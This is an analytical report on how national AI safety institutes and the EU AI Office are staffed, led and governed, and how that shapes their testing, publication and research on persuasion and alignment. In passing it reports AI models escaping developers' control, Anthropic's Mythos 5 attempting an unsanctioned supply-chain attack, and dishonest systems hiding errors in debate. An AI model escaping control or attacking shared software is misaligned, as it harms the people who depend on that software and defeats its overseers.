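Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request access to the models. Providers that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of their global turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

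But the AI Act covers unreleased models poorly because it generally exempts testing that a company does before release. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July therefore fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which was summarising The New York Times. The British institute can test unreleased models because companies give it access. The AI Office can insist on access, but mostly after a model is on the market, when the results can no longer influence the decision to release it. Companies sometimes give the EU access voluntarily too. For example, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the AI Office.

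### Contractors and the scientific panel

The AI safety community is more visible around the AI Office than in its management. In 2025 the Commission tendered €9.08 million of technical work in six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists the subjects of five: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks (harms from how people and institutions use AI).

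A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which models risks, and its subcontractors include the Centre for the Governance of AI. Over three years they will hold workshops with the AI Office, write threat models and benchmarks, try to get frontier models to give dangerous help, and brief the Commission on new developments, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

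If the other contracts also last three years, the whole tender is worth about €3 million a year, a small sum for work of this kind. The tender lets the Commission use people it could not easily employ, including Americans, without putting them through its recruitment system. But the Commission may lose much of their expertise when a contract ends. The safety unit needs enough skilled staff of its own to notice when a contractor's benchmark is weak.

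Other lots went to different kinds of organisation. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes the consultancy's part in the work on sociotechnical risks. The community is probably best represented in the subjects it has studied longest, just as it was among the British Taskforce's partners in 2023.

The AI Act also requires a panel of independent scientists, who can alert the AI Office to serious risks and advise it on which models need the strictest oversight. The European Commission appointed 60 people for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any country. Most work at universities. The citizenship rule for staff does not apply to panel members, and the Commission lists 13 of the 60 under countries outside the EU, including Canada, the United States, China and Egypt. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants barred employees and contractors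 of AI providers, so the panel has no current staff from frontier labs.

At least seven members have worked for AI safety organisations:

| Panel member | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research |
| Charlotte Stix | Apollo Research |
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI |
| Mantas Mazeika | Center for AI Safety |
| Jacob Hilton | Alignment Research Center |
| Hjalmar Wijk | METR |
| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI |

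The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is an academic at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He also has ties to the community, having helped establish the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the University of Cambridge, three of the panel's members work at the Leverhulme centre and two more used to. A larger group has no particular connection with AI safety organisations. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a network of European machine learning researchers.

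Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which the Commission is paying to build tests, and the panel's duties include advising the Commission on how to test models. The bar on contractors who work for AI companies doesn't cover this kind of conflict. Panel members publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can see such links. Abate was also still listed as a panel member in November 2026, after he had become the office's own adviser.

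The panel advises the office but does not do its work. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about recent cases in which developers lost control of models, but the staff in Brussels would have to act on anything it recommended. A separate advisory forum is meant to represent companies and civil society. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 a group of organisations was still complaining to Sioli about delay and secrecy in setting it up (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* gives the text). Researchers worried about extreme risks had a formal channel to the office within weeks of that letter, while campaigners on other harms may have waited longer.

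### Japan and South Korea

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 by adding a secretariat to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the defence ministry and the national police. Five public research and technology bodies also take part, including the research institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office decides government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses the institute's projects. Below them, one team handles strategy, another handles evaluation and research, and a third handles security.

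The director, Akiko Murakami, came from industry, though not from an AI lab. Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami* says she spent 16 years at IBM Research working on language processing and text mining before moving to IBM's Watson product, and joined the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She still works there as an executive officer and has also been chief data officer of the whole Sompo group since 2025, according to the institute's July 2026 presentation.

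Sompo, an insurer, does not train frontier models, so Murakami is not judging her own employer's models. But Sompo buys and uses AI, and the institute writes guidance for companies that do. Japan has let its director hold both jobs for more than two years, whereas in Britain Matt Clifford gave up the ARIA chair over his Anthropic job.

Japan's institute had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, and a draft of the government's AI plan called for doubling that number "immediately", as The Legal Wire reported. The prime minister has since spoken of growing to around 200 people, about the size of the UK institute (JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*). It is unclear how much of this has happened. Adding 170 people would need a different approach from setting up a secretariat, because an agency and a dozen ministries can lend only a limited number of officials who understand language models.

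The structure of Japan's institute suggests that career officials and staff of public research bodies do most of the work, although Japan has not published a breakdown. The AI safety community has little visible presence there. The institute's publications are mostly practical guides for companies on red teaming, data quality, incident response and appointing a chief AI officer. Its working group on evaluation includes healthcare and robotics businesses. The institute does not issue fines or approvals, and could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

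South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory, with eight ETRI employees as its first staff. The institute planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, which noted worries that this was too few. ETRI could supply engineers on the first day, which no institute recruiting on the open market could do. But eight people chosen from one laboratory will mostly have the skills that laboratory already valued.

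South Korea's science ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University who specialises in AI ethics and reliability, as the institute's first director for a three-year term ending in November 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). Kim was still director in 2026, when KDI, a Korean public policy institute, reported a speech about the Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report.

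From the start, Kim has told companies that the institute is not a regulator and will help them compete abroad. A consortium of companies and universities contributes to its work. Kim has also said that the institute will not publish the results of its evaluations (Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*). Withholding them may persuade Korean developers to hand over models early, but it means outside researchers cannot check the tests and the public cannot learn which model did badly.

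In October 2025 Kim told MLex that global institutes were turning from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use, and that a sharp rise in funding for 2026 would pay for more testing and closer work with groups such as Scale AI (Yoo 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Scale AI also has an agreement with the US institute. No AI safety nonprofit has as visible a role in South Korea.

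### Singapore, Canada, France, India and China

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money to study technologies such as privacy-preserving computation. Its head, Lam Kwok Yan, is a professor at the university, and academics do the research.

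Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and divided the research between CIFAR and the National Research Council. CIFAR funds networks of scientists who stay at their own universities. The first co-directors of its programme were Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal. The National Research Council, the government's own laboratory, took on projects chosen by the government. Canada has more links with the AI safety community than most countries in this group, partly because Yoshua Bengio and many of his former students work there. Its institute also joined the UK's Alignment Project, alongside Amazon, Anthropic and civil society groups (UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

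France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA, began in January 2025 without a legal structure or a building of its own. It connects four existing public bodies:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national computer science institute
- LNE, the national measurement laboratory
- PEReN, a group of state data scientists who examine digital platforms

The Prime Minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer France's institute, INESIA. Career officials and state researchers therefore dominate it, and the AI safety community has no formal role.

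India announced its institute the same month. The IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission coordinates projects carried out by universities and other partners, in what is called a "hub and spoke" model. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 as a network that represents Chinese institutions abroad. Its backers include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself and so can be both developer and evaluator. Several Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk with Western colleagues. They are senior academics with access to the state, and few have worked for the nonprofits that make up the AI safety community in Britain and the United States.

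Paying academics is cheap and quick, and it brings in people who would never leave a university for a government post. They can test open-weight models and publicly sold ones, and publish what they find. Testing an unreleased model is harder for them. A lab that shares one will want to know exactly who has access, and a doctoral student may be about to leave for a competitor. The lab also usually needs an answer within weeks, when the professor may be teaching, and a network has no permanent team to do the work. France is better placed than the others to test unreleased models, since ANSSI's staff handle secrets as part of their job, but they are also responsible for the rest of French cybersecurity.

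The international network makes up for some of this by sharing the work. Its members have run joint exercises on how to test foundation models, on how models behave in different languages, and on whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists these among its contributions. Through such exercises, an institute with few staff can learn a method and add a language that British and American testers do not speak.

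### Australia

The Australian government dropped its plans for an AI act and compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses, then announced an institute in its National AI Plan. When it began hiring, it put the institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute has its own technical specialists and also draws on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. It has signed memorandums of understanding with frontier labs that could lead to early access to models, but it has no power to demand that access.

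The first head of Australia's AI Safety Institute is Kate Conroy, a philosopher who has worked in universities, industry and government. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* reports that Conroy previously wrote policy for Queensland's government on assessing AI risks, and will continue to lead work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised the post in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the public service. Conroy's background is in the ethics and governance of AI, especially military AI, rather than the technical study of frontier models.

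Before Australia's institute launched, the charity Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that they were excited about the institute but warned that red tape could put off the best candidates. Australian AI safety campaigners urged people to apply and ran events explaining how public service recruitment works, but the number of those people who got jobs is not public. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* remarks on how much a body with "no real powers" and a modest budget would have to cover, and notes that even its choice of which risks to study would matter a great deal.

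### Moving between institutes

Governments have talked about lending one another staff since the institutes' first year. In May 2024 Britain and Canada announced a partnership that would open "secondment routes" between their institutes, according to the AI Security Institute. The Canadian institute launched six months later. Neither government has said how many people have used the routes.

The recorded moves are ordinary job changes. Grosse-Holz went from the UK institute to the AI Office. According to Transformer, at least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025, where pay is higher and there is less paperwork. Few people have moved, but two experienced testers are a real loss for a safety unit of about 40. Formal loans would avoid this because the lender gets its staff back. They are hard to arrange for the most sensitive work, because a lab's agreement to show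 a model to one government doesn't cover officials from another.

### The institutes side by side

Most of these institutes have not published staff lists, so their main sources of staff are inferred from their structure and named appointments. The details for Singapore, Canada, France, India and China describe arrangements at or soon after each institute's founding.

| Institute | Host | Staff | Main source of staff | Leader's background |
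|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 140 (June 2026), with 71 in the two enforcement units (August 2026) | Career officials, with technical staff on contract | Lucilla Sioli, EU official since 1997 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 (December 2025) | Probably officials and public research staff | Akiko Murakami, IBM and Sompo |
| South Korea | ETRI | 8 (November 2024), about 30 planned | Public laboratory engineers | Kim Myung-joo, professor of information security |
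| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | Academics | Lam Kwok Yan, professor of computer science |
| Canada | Federal government, with CIFAR | Unclear | Academics and government scientists | CIFAR programme led by two professors |
| France | Prime Minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Drawn from four existing bodies (January 2025) | Career officials and state researchers | Unclear |
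| India | IT ministry | Unclear | Academics | Unclear |
| China | Network of universities and laboratories | Unclear | Academics | Unclear |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Unclear | Probably public servants and newly hired specialists | Kate Conroy, philosopher, air force and state government |

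## How the mix of staff changed the way the institutes work

Most of the smaller institutes work much as their hosts do. Singapore's works like a university centre and South Korea's like a public laboratory. The British and American institutes put people with conflicting work habits on the same projects. Engineers from labs and start-ups tend to release a rough version early and fix it later. Academics and researchers from safety nonprofits expect to publish their findings. NIST's scientists draft guidance in public and wait for industry to comment. Intelligence officers share information only with people who need it, and policy officials want to tell their minister about a problem before the press learns of it.

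These habits may explain only part of what an institute does. Both institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models and answer to ministers, and neither has legal power over developers. An institute with quite different staff might have behaved the same way under those conditions.

### Speed

Hogarth gave the fullest account of the start-up approach in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, published in May 2024. He wrote of "this vision of a startup inside the government" and presented the year's work as three products: a round of safety tests, a piece of testing software and an international report on the science of AI risk. He argued that government could keep pace with AI only "if it can ship fast and iterate". In October 2026 the institute still described itself as "a startup in government".

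Hogarth's four progress reports resemble the updates that founders send to investors, which he would have received as an investor himself. He used them to announce new hires and partners, tracked a single headline number in the early ones, and ended the fourth by inviting readers to look at vacancies. He also boasted that the institute's AI agents ranked in the top three on a public benchmark called GAIA. He was writing as the institute's chair and hoping to recruit, so the reports are better evidence of how he wanted it to look than of its everyday work. He mentioned the friction with civil service procedure in only one line, leaving readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

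Ministers' schedules may explain some of the hurry. Hogarth published one report in the same week as the Bletchley summit and another in the same week as the Seoul summit, and career officials can also move fast when a minister needs something to announce. The gaps between reports grew from 53 days to 98 and then 105, and the series ended with the fourth report. Since then, the institute has published reviews about as often as ordinary public bodies do, with one of its first year in November 2024 and one of 2025 thirteen months later.

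The model tests are still fast. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

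The testers acknowledged the limits of their quick evaluation. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their tests, so its overall score rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. They called the findings preliminary and updated the page on 12 August. This is more or less what Hogarth meant by shipping and iterating, and some of the people working this way were NIST staff.

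The rest of NIST moves more slowly. In May 2026 its cybersecurity programme held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. It announced the workshop report almost six months later, on 2 November, in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report mostly records participants' views and identifies areas for future work. The US institute works the same way when it writes guidance. On 24 November it opened its draft on measuring uplift for 90 days of comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

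A recruit from a frontier lab may well find slow consultation on guidelines maddening, but NIST has no legal power to make companies follow its guidelines, and they are more likely to adopt a document they helped to write. An assessment of a particular model goes out of date too quickly for that kind of consultation. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2, and the US institute had finished its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 within 22 days. The institute therefore works slowly on guidelines and quickly on model assessments. People with lab experience probably make the faster work possible, but the company's launch date sets the deadline for tests of unreleased models.

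### Inspect

The UK institute's testing software, Inspect, shows the influence of its staff more clearly. Inspect gives a model tasks supplied by a tester, lets the model use tools over many exchanges, and can have another model mark the answers. The institute made the code public in spring 2024, around the time it published its first technical results. In November 2024 it added dozens of ready-made tests and offered outsiders a bounty for devising new ones.

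Hogarth said that universities, companies, governments and civil society all had a part in testing AI, and that free software would help them work together. He invited people to try Inspect and give feedback. A shared tool also suited an institute that had recruited from many kinds of employer and relied on outside partners. A nonprofit or a foreign institute can use Inspect to repeat a published test without a contract with the British government.

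The staff's own habits are the most likely explanation for the open-source release. Giving away its best product is closer to the customs of academics and software engineers than to those of a start-up, which would usually sell it or at least keep it from competitors. No company agreement required the release, and nothing suggests that ministers asked for it. Hogarth wasn't sure how common it was for governments to release open-source software, but the UK's standard for digital services already told departments to make new code open, so Whitehall was less of an obstacle than he implied.

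### Publication and the American halt of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the US institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

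The institute's output continued in a narrower form, though some later accounts imply a complete halt. On 8 November, for example, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the institute "has stopped publishing its research".

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The institute publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model |
| 5 May | It announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
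| Later in May | The Commerce Department removes details of those agreements from its website |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced models |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 8 July | The institute completes its report on GLM-5.2, which NIST then publishes |
| 23 July | It publishes the Kimi K3 assessment with the UK institute |
| After 14 August | NIST posts an item on GLM-5.3 |
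| 24 November | The institute publishes draft guidance on measuring uplift |

All three models in the table after 9 June are Chinese. On NIST's list of the institute's work, the last report devoted to an American model appears to be a joint one with the UK institute from late 2024, so the institute stopped publishing reports on individual American models well before the June instruction. Some information about American models still comes out indirectly, because the testers need them as a comparison for the Chinese ones. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

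Members of both parties in Congress objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement in testing but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

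Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for "specific justifications" by 1 September for the halt and for the removal of documents about testing agreements. He also complained that recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to research that subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which gives the administration wide discretion over what to publish.

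The administration has not given a full public explanation. According to the Journal's sources, it wanted a pause while officials carried out the June order, and it worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither reason fully explains the halt. The White House settled its testing framework in August, but the Associated Press was still describing a halt in November. Anthropic also released a public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards, the same week the Journal reported the halt. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, but an agency can leave out the dangerous parts, as the institutes do when they keep some of their tests private.

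A third possibility is rivalry inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. These accounts come from anonymous sources who may have been on the losing side. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

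The halt came from a rule change by someone above the staff, not from a change of staff. Most of the people who had published in May were still there in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, cites two sources who said the institute was continuing its tests and research, and describes Paul Christiano as still its head of AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own results that month on the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

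Some American work now reaches the public through a company. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it the first from the company's partnership with the institute. Outsiders can run a published benchmark themselves, but it does not replace the government's judgement of a particular unreleased model.

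### Secrecy

National security staff know things that other recruits don't. Whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous depends partly on what hostile groups already know and can make, and much of that information is classified. Staff with security clearance can compare test results with it, but colleagues without clearance may not be allowed to see the comparison, even if they designed the test. Vetting also shrinks the pool of recruits. Former staff such as Peter Wallich have criticized it, though Wallich now trains people for jobs in AI safety and so has an interest in making government easier for them to join.

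The UK institute continued to publish under an intelligence officer, Adam Beaumont from GCHQ, who ran it for about a year from September 2025. In that time it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of evaluations, along with a review of its own year and the July results on Chinese models. Beaumont's influence may have been greatest on what the institute held back, which can't be judged from its publications.

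In October 2026, after he had left, the AI Security Institute also published something more awkward, an investigation of an incident of its own. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to compromise software that other people rely on, in an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Engineers commonly write up their failures so that others can avoid them. The institute may also have judged that the story would come out anyway.

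In the United States, secrecy has come less from the institute's hiring than from the government's decision to give some of the work to other agencies. NIST gives the institute the lead on unclassified evaluations, but Trump's June order set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the agencies jointly responsible for that process are the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattack. Budd writes that the order also lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. NIST scientists, who are used to public comment periods, have no equivalent say in when the assessments are shared.

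The new arrangement also has staffing problems. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. The institute has some role in the classified work. Its May agreements allowed government evaluators to test models in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but the Commerce Department has since taken down the official description of them.

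The secrecy also covers the testing rules. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework. Cairncross's former office later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Technical staff at the US institute could not have decided whether to release them.

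Company agreements are the strongest rival explanation for secrecy in both countries. A lab that hands over an unreleased model expects the testers to protect its commercial secrets. Testing open-weight models involves no such condition, and in the summer of 2026 both institutes published detailed results on Chinese ones. This fits the idea that institutes publish most freely about models they did not have to ask for. But the joint reports of late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, show that a developer can accept publication, so the agreements limit publication without ruling it out.

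### Who has the last word

The UK institute has usually paired a technical leader with someone who knows Whitehall, so that findings reach a department that can use them. Geoffrey Irving has written warmly about advising teams across the institute, and Hogarth thanked the officials who had "shown me how the sausage is made". Both men helped to lead the institute, and Irving still advises it, so they had little reason to dwell on quarrels between researchers and officials. Their accounts include no such quarrels, but this is weak evidence that there were none.

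On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister about the state of AI, a rare public example of how a technical judgement reaches the top of government. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

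De Zoete and Burnikell did not soften their warning, despite their long experience of Whitehall. Andy Burnham read parts of their letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to a transcript posted by the MP who had questioned him (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It was on the government's website within hours. But it was Burnham who decided to publish it, and the warning suited him because he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. A finding that embarrassed a prime minister would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

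The institute has been less forthcoming when Parliament has set the terms. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left his committee's request for a meeting in July unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. A start-up-like impatience with procedure might explain this, as might the summer's upheaval, when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office and changed its director.

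The US institute had less influence over the biggest decisions of 2026. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the institute appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the outcome and described a struggle between advisers with access to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The institute also played only a small part in the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approve it.

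Transformer compared this with Britain, where the institute passes its findings to other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by the American one. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so the outlet is not a neutral judge of which kind of institute works best, but anyone can check the companies' documents.

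Neither the UK nor the American institute can make a company or a minister act on a finding, so legal status cannot explain the gap between them. The UK institute's much larger staff and budget may be enough to explain why it found more flaws. Personal connections probably helped it get the government's attention. Jade Leung was advising the Prime Minister while she ran the technical work, and Beaumont had worked in intelligence. The American institute had able researchers, but the White House removed Collin Burns, the only director who came straight from a lab, within days. British ministers also never had to choose between an institute's advice and the interests of a national champion like OpenAI or Anthropic.

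Some members of Congress want to strengthen the US institute's legal position through the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write its duties into law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and might resist a finding that hurts an American company. According to Transformer, the bill would mainly let the institute continue its present work with more security and a little more money. Officials could still ignore the results.

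## Did staff or ministers set the research priorities?

When an institute hires a specialist in human behaviour and then publishes a large study of persuasion, the specialist may have prompted the study, or ministers may have picked the subject first and then looked for someone to study it. If the government decides what to research, staff backgrounds matter much less than critics of the staff suppose.

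If staff set the priorities, recruits brought their research agendas with them. A subject should then be missing from official plans, or mentioned only vaguely, until the right person arrives. The work should resemble the recruit's earlier research, continue after a change of minister, and fade when the recruit leaves. If the government set the priorities and staff adapted, the subject should appear in an official document before the hire, and the work should change soon after a new instruction, even if the same people are in post.

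Publication dates can be misleading evidence of who set the priorities, because researchers often help to draft the plans that ministers sign. When Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented the UK institute's founding paper to Parliament in November 2023, David Krueger and other early recruits had already been planning the institute's research for months, so any subject in the paper could have come from them.

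| Date | Persuasion | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding paper lists persuasion as a subject for testing | Founding paper promises basic safety research, with no alignment among its examples |
| February 2024 | Hogarth announces Chris Summerfield's appointment | Hogarth announces Geoffrey Irving's appointment |
| September 2024 | Study of whether people want human-like AI | Irving is working mainly on safety cases |
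| February 2025 | Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Same |
| April 2025 | | New Alignment Team presents its plans |
| July 2025 | Researchers release the persuasion study | Alignment Project opens |
| December 2025 | *Science* publishes the study | |
| February 2026 | | Funding passes £27 million |

### Persuasion

The UK government made persuasion a subject for evaluation before it announced who would lead the work. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for evaluation, and persuasion came under two of them. It was listed as a capability that criminals or propagandists might misuse, and as one of AI's effects on society, along with bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. Three months later, Hogarth announced that Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts.

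Summerfield's arrival coincided with a narrower definition of societal impact. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that tests in this area would examine how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for, without mentioning bias or discrimination. He also announced the departure of Rumman Chowdhury, who had specialised in such harms. Hogarth was giving examples rather than a full list, so the omission does not prove that anyone had dropped bias, but his examples suited Summerfield, a psychologist, better than Chowdhury, an auditor of algorithms.

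The institute's later work on what it calls Human Influence continued in the same direction. In September 2024 it published a study of whether people want AI to behave more like a human. A year later it reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. The largest project, on political persuasion, followed in December 2025.

For that project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain for three experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with a language model for two to ten turns. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. They used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control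 group that had no persuasive conversation.

The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. An older version, which was probably the same size but had different post-training (the training a developer adds after a model has learned from its main body of text), managed less than 9. The team also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

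| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o holds a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Researchers tell the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Developer uses ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
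| Model receives personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers also used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 claims the models had made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this does not mean false claims persuade people better. A model that includes more facts may run out of reliable ones. It is also unclear whether people would have such long political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

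The project looks like the work of academics. Five of its ten authors gave the institute as an affiliation, and two of those five, including Summerfield, were also at Oxford. The other five came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Hackenburg and colleagues asked a general scientific question and published the answer in a leading journal. A government that only wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous would have asked for something quicker and narrower. So the institute studied persuasion because of its mandate, but it ran randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people because of who its staff were.

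### Alignment

Staff influence better explains the work on alignment. The founding paper promised research on safer AI in areas that others neglected. Its examples included the effects of synthetic training data, the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create, and responsible open-source development. None was about supervising models more capable than people, the problem Irving had built his career on.

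In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls a meeting he had while deciding whether to take the job. Evaluations already made up most of the institute's technical work, so he asked what would be left for him to do. Somebody replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He later spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control.

This suggests that Irving helped to define his own job. But on the same day as his appointment, two months before he started, Hogarth announced that the institute wanted to "look beyond evaluations" to basic safety research. The institute may have decided to broaden its work and then sought someone like him, or the whiteboard may have helped to persuade it.

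By April 2025 the institute had a separate Alignment Team. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described it as a new team that would both do and fund research. The team would take a proposal for making AI safe, write out the full argument that the proposal would work, and turn each step that nobody could yet support into a smaller problem for specialists.

One of Pfau's main examples was debate, the idea Irving is best known for. Debate has a known weakness: a dishonest system can hide its error in an argument too complicated for its opponent to check, so arguing honestly may take far more computation than arguing dishonestly. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, are well placed to work on this weakness even if they have never worked on AI.

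In Cognitive Revolution's March 2026 podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving traced much of his research since joining OpenAI, including debate, to ideas from complexity theory about checking the work of a more powerful computer. The team's interest in complexity theory therefore closely matches his own research history.

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with support from Anthropic, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). The Alignment Project gives researchers up to £1 million each and awarded more than £27 million (about $36 million) to over 60 projects in its first round. Microsoft and the Australian institute also back it, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

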